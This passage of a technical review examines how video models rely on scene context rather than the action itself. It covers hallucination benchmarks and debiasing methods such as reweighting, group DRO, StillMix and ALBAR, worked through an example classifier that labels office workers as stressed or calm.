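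To write the questions, they asked GPT-4-turbo for actions that were likely in a named place, such as dunking on a basketball court. Each pair has one question whose right answer is "yes" and one about a false suggestion, whose right answer is "no". The unusual videos also have a pair about the place, where the false suggestion is somewhere the action usually happens, such as a boxing ring. A model gets credit only if it answers both questions in a pair correctly. Random answers would score 25%, and a model that always answered "yes" would score zero.

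| Model | Empty places | Action in an unusual place | Place of an unusual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 15.31% | 5.84% | 5.98% |
| VideoChat | 33.61% | 22.11% | 24.20% |
| Chat-UniVi | 6.66% | 22.53% | 23.37% |
| VideoChat2 | 30.78% | 42.00% | 51.04% |
| ST-LLM | 24.79% | 44.37% | 36.30% |
| MASH-VLM | 54.91% | 38.39% | 80.25% |

Many of these scores are below 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Video-ChatGPT does worse than random guessing, so it probably gave the same answer to both questions in most pairs. It may have done so because it tends to say "yes" rather than because it relies on the setting, and we can't tell which from the combined score.

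Bae and colleagues designed MASH-VLM to confuse actions with places less often. It divides the visual tokens into spatial ones, which summarise what the video looks like, and temporal ones, which summarise each frame and the changes between frames. The language model can't pass information directly between the two groups. MASH-VLM also numbers the tokens so that neither group is systematically closer to the question. Blocking the direct exchange raised the average UNSCENE score from 42.10% to 45.36%, and the new numbering raised it to 57.85%.

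MASH-VLM is much better than the other models at recognising the place and at handling empty places, but VideoChat2 and ST-LLM both beat it on actions in unusual places, which its average score obscures. This may be because its temporal tokens include a summary of each whole frame, so they still carry information about the setting. The weakness is relevant to the office classifier, where recognising the action matters more than naming the room.

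MASH-VLM's training data included clips from WebVid, the stock footage collection, and six other datasets. Of these results, MASH-VLM's has the closest link to stock footage, but the comparison doesn't show what the stock clips contributed.

### Sitting at a piano without playing it

A clip of someone doing something close to the action is a harder test than a clip of an empty room. *Learning to Deny* (Abdullah, Azad and Rawat, June 2026) introduced UCF101-AD, a benchmark of YouTube clips in which the people, objects and place suggest an action that never happens. For example, someone is near a piano but doesn't play it, or basketball players dribble and pass but nobody dunks. The test has 3,549 of these clips and 675 in which the action does happen.

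For each clip without the action, the model gets 11 options: the tempting action, nine unrelated actions and "none". Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. Most of the 20 models scored above 90% on clips where the action happens, but the best score on clips where it doesn't was 51.5%, from VideoLLaMA3-7B. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 45.7%, GPT-4o mini 21.5%, and most of the others between 20% and 35%. Models that write out their reasoning before answering usually did worse than versions that don't. Kimi-VL scored 20.9% with reasoning and 29.6% without it, although reasoning raised Ovis2.5-9B from 34.1% to 40.4%.

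When Abdullah and colleagues replaced the tempting action with an unrelated one, Ovis2.5-9B's score rose from 34.1% to 93.9%, and all but two of the models scored above 80%. So most models will answer "none" when no other option fits. The wording of the original question may explain some of the errors, because it asks for the caption that describes the clip most accurately. "Playing a piano" is wrong for someone sitting at a piano, but it is closer than every other option except "none".

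Thirty-six people judged whether a particular action was absent from a clip, and they were right 86.6% of the time. The best model's score of 51.5% isn't directly comparable, because the model had the harder task of choosing from 11 options. The closest equivalent for the models was a yes/no question, such as whether someone is playing a piano, on which Oryx-7B scored 79.5%. Even this comparison is rough, because the right answer was "no" for every clip, so always answering "no" would have scored 100%.

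A long prompt that told models to check for contact and movement before naming an action helped some of them. On clips from Something-Something with the correct action removed from the options, it raised Ovis2.5-9B's accuracy from 16.0% to 37.4%. But a prompt that only made the model answer "none" more often would also raise accuracy on these clips, so the test should also include questions where one of the actions is correct.

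### Choosing traps by how often they occur

In *MoHallBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how often actions and places occur together, instead of relying on an annotator's or a language model's idea of what suits a place. Their benchmark, from July 2026, contains 11,306 clips. The questions about places use Charades, a collection of videos in which people act out everyday activities at home from short scripts. These clips are staged, but not sold as stock footage.

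An action can be common in a place simply because it is common everywhere. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing how often the action occurs in the place with how often it occurs overall:

PMI(place, action) = ln [ P(action | place) / P(action) ]

In the office example, 95% of the office clips show a stressed employee, compared with 50% of all clips, so the PMI of "office" and "stressed" is ln(0.95 / 0.50) = 0.64. The PMI of "office" and "calm" is ln(0.05 / 0.50) = −2.30, because calm employees are less common in office clips than overall. If 80% of the clips in both kinds of room showed someone sitting, sitting would be very common in offices, but its PMI with "office" would be ln(0.80 / 0.80) = 0, because it would be just as common in the other room. In Charades, "kitchen" and "cooking" have a PMI of 1.84, so cooking is about six times as common in kitchens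 as overall.

For each clip, Chen and colleagues chose a trap, an action that is common in that kind of place and has a positive PMI but doesn't happen in the clip. They asked the models about it in two ways, such as "Does the video show someone cooking?" and "Does the video show no one cooking?" If nobody is cooking, the right answers are "no" and "yes". The table gives the accuracy of five of the ten models on these traps. Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo-2-8B are among the newest models in any test described here.

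| Model | Ordinary question | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 11.6% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.7% | 0.2% |
| Molmo-2-8B | 84.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2% | 52.7% |
| Perception-LM-8B | 83.9% | 60.3% |

Averaged over the ordinary and reversed questions, Qwen2.5-VL scores about 43% and Qwen2-VL about 39%. On the ordinary question alone, Qwen2.5-VL would seem to handle the traps well and Qwen2-VL to fail nearly all of them. Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" to almost every reversed question, whether or not the action was happening. It may tend to answer "no" to questions of this form, or it may not process "no one" properly.

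Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the ordinary question fell from 89.4% for the traps least common in the place to 47.6% for the most common. Its accuracy on the reversed question was 43.0% for the least common traps and 49.6% for the most common. That accuracy should have fallen too if the model had only become more confident that the action was happening. So part of the effect seems to be that the model is more likely to answer "yes" when a question mentions a familiar action, even if its two answers contradict each other.

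Surprisingly, among the traps that were common in their place, Qwen3-VL was more accurate on those with the highest PMI (66.6% over both questions) than on those with the lowest (41.7%). Chen and colleagues suggest that actions such as picking something up are plausible almost anywhere, so the model answers "yes" with little evidence. Annotators may also have missed some of these small actions, in which case "yes" was the right answer. Either explanation suggests that the place doesn't explain all of the errors, because low-PMI actions are the hardest to predict from the place.

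More frames didn't solve the problem either. In a similar test with object-based traps, Chen and colleagues increased Qwen3-VL's input from 2 frames to 128. Its accuracy rose from 31.9% to 76.4% on actions that were present but fell from 73.8% to 43.9% on actions that were absent. Extra frames helped InternVL3 choose between two actions on swapped clips, but a model can improve at that task and still become more likely to accept an action that isn't happening.

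### Three causes of the same wrong answer

Suppose an engineer shows a video-language model a clip of a calm employee in a glass-walled office and asks whether the employee is stressed. If the model answers "yes", it may be relying on the sight of the office, it may have learned from text that office workers are often stressed, or it may tend to answer "yes" to any question.

MoHallBench's reversed questions make it the best of the three benchmarks for detecting a tendency to say "yes". In its multiple-choice version, where "yes" isn't an option, all ten models still chose the trap more often than a random wrong action (10.8% versus 2.7% for Qwen3-VL). A tendency to say "yes" therefore can't be the whole explanation.

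UCF101-AD also provides some evidence, because it has both multiple-choice and yes/no questions about the same clips. VideoLLaMA3-7B had the best multiple-choice score but the worst yes/no score (36.8%), while Oryx-7B scored 22.1% on multiple choice and 79.5% on yes/no. Abdullah and colleagues nevertheless argue that the two kinds of error are "tightly correlated", since models tended to make both on the same clips. The average correlation was 0.388, so one kind of error accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other. Some clips also look more like the missing action than others, and that alone would produce a correlation.

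None of the three benchmarks clearly separates reliance on the visible scene from expectations learned from text. GPT-4-turbo wrote UNSCENE's false suggestions without seeing any video, so they are the actions a language model associates with the place. MoHallBench's multiple-choice questions about places name the place, so a model could choose "cooking" just because the question mentions a kitchen. Testing the models without the video would help, because any preference for the wrong answer that fits the place would then have to come from the text.

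For the office example, an engineer could test for each cause separately:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to say "yes" | Show the same clip and ask whether the employee is calm | The model answers "yes" again |
| Expectation learned from text | Describe an employee in an office or at home in words, without video, and offer "stressed" and "calm" as options | The model chooses "stressed" more often for the office |
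| Reliance on the visible scene | Show the same performance in both rooms, offer the same two options, and don't name the room | The model chooses "stressed" more often for the office |

A model could show both of the last two results if it recognises the office in the video and then applies an association it learned from text. In that case, fine-tuning it on clips of calm people in offices might not remove the association, because the model would also have learned it from text.

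## What reduces reliance on the setting, and what does it cost?

The most reliable remedy is to change the training clips. If stressed and calm employees appear equally often in each kind of room, the room can't predict the label. An engineer who can't get such clips can change how the network learns from the ones available. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary clips by zero to three percentage points, although some methods lower it far more. On real clips of actions in unusual places, it raises accuracy by two or three points at most. Researchers tested these methods on YouTube videos, film clips, still images and computer-rendered people, but not on staged stock footage.

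### Filling in the missing pairs

The office example has 475 clips of each usual pair and 25 of each unusual one. To balance them without discarding anything, the engineer needs another 450 clips of stressed people at home and 450 of calm people in offices. A search for "stressed" will mostly return more office clips. It would be better to search for home scenes and label the people by hand, though commissioning clips is more dependable.

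New clips can also introduce a new cue. If one contributor films all the extra clips of stressed people at home with a handheld camera, a shaky picture will predict stress among the home clips. Each contributor should therefore film both behaviours.

The cost of filming grows quickly with the number of pairs of behaviour and setting. A hundred behaviours in ten settings make 1,000 pairs, and filming each pair once for training and once for testing takes 2,000 shoots. Many of these aren't worth filming, since the engineer only needs the settings where the classifier will be used.

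### Giving rare pairs more weight

A cheaper option is to make each clip of a rare pair count for more in training. With N clips in four groups, and n_g clips in group g, the weight that balances the groups is

w_g = N / (4 n_g)

In the office example, clips of a usual pair get a weight of 0.53 each and clips of an unusual pair get 10. Every group then has a total weight of 250, and the room rule scores 50% on the weighted clips. If the network can identify the behaviour correctly in 80% of clips, the best rule now relies on the behaviour.

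The drawback is that 50 clips carry half the weight. By a common formula, (Σw)² / Σw², the effective number of clips falls from 1,000 to 190. The real number is even lower if the 25 clips of stressed people at home are takes from one shoot, because the extra weight on them then mostly trains the network on one home.

Weighting cannot balance the labels in a setting where one label has no clips. Suppose the library has no clips of stressed people at home. Every home clip is then labeled calm, whatever its weight, so the rule "home means calm" never causes an error in training. The engineer could discard the home clips and balance the two labels within offices, but the network would then have no training on homes. If the library also has no clips of calm people in offices, the setting determines the label in every clip, and no weights can separate the two.

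An engineer without room labels could use REPAIR, Li and Vasconcelos's method for learning a weight for every clip. It gives less weight to clips that a classifier can label easily from a chosen kind of feature, such as static appearance. REPAIR substantially reduced the measured bias of their datasets, while choosing clips at random did not. But it also can't supply a combination of action and room that is missing from the footage.

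### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst. The training objective is

minimise over F: max over g of the average of ℓ(F(x), y) in group g

The table applies it to three classifiers from the office example, using cross-entropy as the loss.

| Classifier | Average loss | Loss on usual pairs | Loss on unusual pairs |
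|---|---|---|---|
| Room only | 0.20 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Room and behaviour | 0.16 | 0.05 | 2.27 |
| Behaviour only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training selects the classifier that uses both behaviour and setting because it has the lowest average loss. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group, so it selects the classifier that uses only behaviour. That classifier's worst-group loss is 0.50, compared with 2.27 for the one that uses both cues.

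This works in theory, but it can fail with a large network. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that a network that fits every training clip perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so there is almost nothing left to reduce in the worst one. The network can still do badly on new examples from that group. In the office example, it could rely on the room for most clips and memorise the 50 exceptions.

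One solution was to keep the network from fitting the training data so closely, either by penalizing large weights more strongly or by ending training early. Combined with group DRO, this raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. None of the three tasks used video.

Group DRO also needs labelled examples of every group. Li and colleagues consider this impractical for action recognition in general, and give the example of people playing soccer in tuxedos on beaches. It is practical for two behaviours and two rooms. But group DRO balances only the cues the engineer has labelled, so a network could still rely on close-ups or laptops.

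### Making the scene hard to recognise

Choi and colleagues tried to remove the scene from the network's features. Their training procedure has four parts:

1. A network trained on photographs of places estimates the scene in each clip, so nobody has to label it.
2. A small scene classifier tries to predict that scene from the action network's features.
3. The action network learns to name the action while making the scene classifier's predictions worse.
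4. Software covers the people in a copy of each clip with the frame's average colour. On these copies, the network learns to spread its probability evenly over all the actions.

For ordinary clips, the action network minimises

L = L_action − λ L_scene

where both terms are cross-entropies and λ was 0.5. The minus sign rewards features from which the scene classifier does badly. For the masked copies, the network maximises the entropy of its answer, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is highest when every action has the same probability.

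The scene classifier's accuracy fell from 29.7% to 2.9%, where guessing would score 0.3%. Choi and colleagues then trained the network further on three other datasets. Accuracy rose from 53.6% to 56.7% on HMDB51, from 83.5% to 84.5% on UCF-101, and from 18.0% to 20.5% on Diving48. The relative gains were larger where the setting was less predictive of the action, with a correlation of −0.90 across seven test splits.

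These ordinary held-out tests on new collections show that the features transfer better, but not that the network relies on the person when the person and the scene point to different actions. When Li and colleagues tested the method on clips with replaced backgrounds, it made little difference on Kinetics and lowered Swin-T's accuracy on HMDB51 from 43.93% to 40.02%.

Hiding the scene completely would also reduce accuracy in the office example. A classifier that recognised stress perfectly would answer "stressed" for 95% of the office clips and 5% of the home clips, so its answers would reveal the room. If it had to answer "stressed" equally often in both rooms, it could be right on at most 55% of the clips. Balancing the pairs first, by filming or weighting, removes this conflict.

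The method doesn't target clothes, equipment or the people themselves, and Choi and colleagues leave objects and people to future work.

### Mixing in still frames

StillMix, the method that Li and colleagues propose, tries to weaken all static cues without naming them:

1. Train a reference network to predict the action from single frames.
2. Collect the frames that it classifies with the highest confidence.
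3. Blend one of these frames into every frame of another training clip, and keep that clip's label.

If x is the clip, z is the still frame and a is a number between 0 and 1, the new clip is

x̃ = a x + (1 − a) z

with z repeated for the length of the clip. A calm person at home might now appear with a faint glass-walled office over the picture, but the label is still "calm".

Suppose the collected frames show offices and homes equally often, and the network can't tell which of two overlaid rooms belongs to the clip. Half the mixed clips then show two rooms of the same kind, and the room rule is right on 95% of them. The other half show one of each, so the rule is right only half the time. Its accuracy on mixed clips is therefore 72.5%, less than the 80% from reading behaviour. The room rule is still more accurate than reading behaviour on clips that show only one kind of room.

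Keeping the label was essential. When Li and colleagues also mixed the labels in proportion to the pictures, TSM's contrasted accuracy on HMDB51 (the share of clips it classifies correctly when moving but incorrectly when frozen) fell from 33.14% to 5.06%. Choosing frames with the reference network mattered much less, improving contrasted accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.5 points over randomly picked frames in six comparisons. An engineer could skip the network and probably keep most of the benefit, although it adds only about 8% to the training time.

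StillMix helped UniFormerV2, the large network that starts from CLIP's weights, much less than it helped smaller networks. On Kinetics, it raised UniFormerV2's contrasted accuracy by about two points, compared with 13 for Swin-T. StillMix also does not reduce reliance on moving cues, so a classifier that mistakes stepping backwards for kicking would still do so.

### Penalising answers to a frozen clip

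Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025), in *ALBAR*, use the network's own answers as the warning sign. They repeat one frame of a training clip x to make a frozen clip x̄, and run the same network F on both. If p and p̄ are the predicted probabilities for the moving and frozen clips, y is the correct label and CE is the cross-entropy, the loss is

L = CE(p, y) − w₁ CE(p̄, y) + w₂ Σ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ + w₃ ‖∇F(x̄)‖

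The first term rewards the right answer on the moving clip, and the second penalises it on the frozen one. The third rewards an even spread of probability on the frozen clip. The fourth makes training more stable by discouraging the network from reacting strongly to small changes in the frozen clip. The method doesn't require labelling scenes or locating people.

In an experiment without the last two terms, the network satisfied the penalty but still learned the static cues. It confidently chose a wrong action on frozen clips, so its accuracy on them fell to zero. Contrasted accuracy on HMDB51 rose from 27.84% to 42.29%, but accuracy on moving people with new backgrounds fell slightly, from 43.93% to 42.29%.

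This makes the frozen-clip results hard to interpret even for the full method, since ALBAR trains on the same kind of clip that the test uses. A network could learn to spread its probability across the classes when nothing moves and still rely on the setting when something does. Tests with moving people are better evidence. SCUBA puts moving people on new backgrounds, and ARAS contains real clips in rare scenes. The table gives results on both for Swin-T on Kinetics, from two teams whose starting networks differ.

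| Training | Tested by | Ordinary clips | SCUBA | ARAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Li and colleagues | 73.95% | 41.74% | 60.17% |
| Choi and colleagues' method | Li and colleagues | 72.23% | 42.34% | 60.26% |
| StillMix | Li and colleagues | 73.86% | 44.10% | 62.49% |
| Ordinary | Fioresi and colleagues | 68.13% | 42.97% | 57.57% |
| StillMix | Fioresi and colleagues | 67.27% | 45.83% | 59.21% |
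| ALBAR | Fioresi and colleagues | 67.58% | 44.75% | 59.79% |
| ALBAR and StillMix | Fioresi and colleagues | 68.10% | 46.52% | 60.17% |

StillMix and ALBAR lowered accuracy on ordinary clips by less than a point and raised it on ARAS by about two points. ARAS is small enough that a gain of this size could be partly luck, but both teams found one for StillMix, which makes that gain more believable. ALBAR's gains were larger on HMDB51, where SCUBA accuracy rose from 43.93% to 53.53%.

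Too strong a penalty can lower accuracy. On HMDB51, raising the penalty's weight, w₁, from 1 to 4 cut accuracy on ordinary clips from 73.20% to 51.50%. SCUBA accuracy fell to 27.76%, far below that of ordinary training. An engineer therefore needs validation clips in unusual settings to choose the weight.

Fioresi and colleagues acknowledge that ALBAR assumes no static information is useful. This is a poor assumption for stress, since a single frame can show a person's head in their hands. A variation they tested on Waterbirds may avoid this problem by using the empty background as the second input instead of a frozen frame. Accuracy on the worst group, water birds on land, rose from 50.00% to 59.50%, and no other group lost more than half a percentage point. With footage of the empty office, which background subtraction also needs, the penalty would apply to the room and not to the person's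 posture.

### Separating static from moving information

In September 2025, Kobayashi and colleagues trained two networks together. One receives the normal clip and makes the final prediction. The other can use only static information, because it processes frames separately or receives them shuffled or frozen. Training pushes the first network's features to be statistically independent of the second's. In some versions, the first network is also trained to make the scene hard to predict, much as in Choi and colleagues' method.

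On 32 Kinetics actions that people find hard to recognise with the frames out of order, a network with ordinary training was 80.9% accurate. On clips with swapped backgrounds, it chose the background's action in 36.3% of its mistakes. The version that reduced this share most, to 27.5%, was only 69.5% accurate on ordinary clips. A milder version reduced it to 31.8% and kept 78.0% accuracy. The network had apparently been getting a good deal of its accuracy from static cues, even for actions that supposedly depend on movement.

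The trade-off was better on UCF-101. One version lowered the share of mistakes in which the model chose the background's action from 32.7% to 25.7%, while accuracy on ordinary clips fell only from 91.8% to 91.3%. The added scene penalty gave inconsistent results, and Kobayashi and colleagues say its effect seems to depend heavily on the dataset and settings. Models with more independent features didn't reliably rely less on the background either. The method also treats posture and clothing as static, so it may discard useful evidence along with the background.

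### Showing the network the person separately

A network that receives only the person loses about half its accuracy on Kinetics, as Zhou and colleagues found. They therefore tried giving it both the whole clip and a copy with everything except the person blacked out. Two designs process the copies in separate branches and then add or stack the features. A third, called Weighted-Focus, uses the outline of the person to decide how much each part of the picture counts:

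weight = (1 + α) M + (1 − α)(1 − M)

M is 1 on the person and 0 elsewhere, and the network sets α for each clip. At α = 1, the person is given twice the weight and the background is given none.

They also trained each design with extra clips showing the person in front of a random photograph of a place. Background error in the table is the share of swapped clips that the network labels with the background's action.

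| Input | Ordinary clips | Background error | Ordinary clips, extra training | Background error, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole clip | 49.9% | 23.4% | 46.6% | 14.4% |
| Person only | 23.5% | 2.1% | 23.3% | 2.2% |
| Both, added | 52.2% | 20.4% | 39.7% | 7.7% |
| Both, stacked | 51.5% | 19.8% | 43.0% | 8.6% |
| Weighted-Focus | 52.0% | 19.6% | 23.9% | 1.9% |

Weighted-Focus reduced reliance on the background by 3.78 percentage points, the figure given in the paper's abstract, and raised accuracy on ordinary clips by about two points. Methods rarely improve both. But the network still labelled only 12.8% of the swapped clips with the person's action, and more often chose the action that matched the background.

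Adding the pasted clips to training reduced the ordinary network's background error by nine points but lowered its accuracy on ordinary clips by 3.4 points. That trade-off seems better if backgrounds will change in use, and the finished classifier doesn't have to find people's outlines. The same extra clips reduced Weighted-Focus's background error much more, apparently because it learned to ignore the background almost completely, but its accuracy on ordinary clips fell to that of the person-only network.

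The swapped test clips resemble the extra training clips, so results on them may overstate the benefit of this kind of training. On Mimetics, which contains real clips of people miming, the ordinary network improved from 6.87% to 10.24%. None of the designs removes clothes or skin tone as cues, since both are part of the person.

### Training on rendered people first

Computer graphics can put any movement in any room, so rendered clips are an attractive way to supply combinations of movement and setting that real footage lacks. Kim, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tested such clips for pretraining in *How Transferable are Video Representations Based on Synthetic Data?* Their benchmark, SynAPT, has 150,000 rendered clips of 150 actions. They trained one network on these clips and another on an equally large sample of Kinetics, then trained both further on six collections of real video.

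The table gives the results for TSN, which processes frames separately. Bias is the measure from *RESOUND*, here for features learned from photographs. (The logarithm has a different base, so these scores aren't comparable with those in *RESOUND* itself.)

| Collection | Bias | Kinetics first | Rendered clips first |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 6.04 | 86.17% | 83.40% |
| HMDB51 | 4.30 | 57.45% | 54.38% |
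| Something-Something (half the labels) | 3.57 | 48.50% | 49.69% |
| Diving48 | 2.40 | 62.84% | 63.50% |
| Furniture assembly | 2.06 | 42.07% | 42.68% |
| People filmed from drones | 2.01 | 32.45% | 35.57% |

Training on rendered clips gave worse results than training on real video from Kinetics for the two collections with the most bias, UCF-101 and HMDB51, and slightly better results for the other four. Kim and colleagues conclude that real video mainly adds knowledge of scenes and objects. But UCF-101 and HMDB51 may also resemble Kinetics in other ways, such as the kinds of action and how people filmed them, which would produce the same pattern.

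The study doesn't show that starting with rendered people prevents a shortcut. Each network was trained further on real clips before the test and could have learned the link between action and setting then. The rendered clips weren't neutral either, since photograph features alone identified the action in 22.32% of them, compared with 44.67% of the Kinetics sample. For the office classifier, rendering stressed and calm people in both rooms and adding these clips to the final stage of training would be more useful. The network might then learn the animators' idea of stress, as it might learn an actor's.

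### When the setting is legitimate evidence

Reducing reliance on the setting could make classifiers worse, since the setting often helps to identify the action. For example, when Băltărețu and colleagues rendered clips with a more suitable setting for each action, every network they tested became more accurate.

The objection is strongest when the setting is part of what the label means. The same arm movements count as swimming in water but as exercising on a mat. Removing the water makes the label harder to determine wherever the classifier is used, because swimming always happens in water. The office, by contrast, is not part of what "stressed" means. It only makes the label more likely, which helps for as long as stress and offices tend to occur together.

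Whether a classifier should follow the room or the behaviour depends on how often the two appear in their usual pairing. Suppose they do in a share r of the clips the classifier is used on. A classifier that follows the room is right on that share, and suppose one that reads only behaviour is right on 80% of clips. If all errors are equally bad, following the room is better when r is above 80%.

Errors in unusual settings may be worse than others. If each one costs k times as much as an error in a usual setting, following the room is cheaper only when

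k < r / (4(1 − r))

The limit is 4.75 when r is 95%, as in training, 2.25 when r is 90%, and 0.25 when r is 50%. A stock library that tags its own uploads should probably let its classifier use the room, because the pairing will persist and a wrong tag does little harm. A company that checks on its employees' wellbeing should not let its classifier use the room if failing to notice a stressed person at home is more than about five times as bad as an ordinary mistake, even if 95% of its clips match the training pairs.

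The average also doesn't show which people are misclassified. The room rule would label someone who always works from home "calm" every day, however they felt. An employer might reasonably reject the rule even when using the room improves overall accuracy.

Removing one cue can also make a network depend more on another. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that this can happen in a simple linear model. They also prove that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the feature occurs equally often with every label. Their experiments with online comments and photographs of faces are consistent with these results. They show that robust self-training can avoid the loss of overall accuracy. Because reliance can shift to other cues, an engineer who removes the glass walls should test again for reliance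 on laptops, clothes and close-ups.

An engineer could leave open the choice of whether to use the setting by training one part of the classifier on balanced clips to score the person's behaviour, and another part to score the room. The stock library could add the two scores, while the employer used only the behaviour score. If the employer later measured how often stress and offices occur together in its own footage, it could add the room score, adjusted to the odds in that footage instead of the 19 to 1 in the stock clips.
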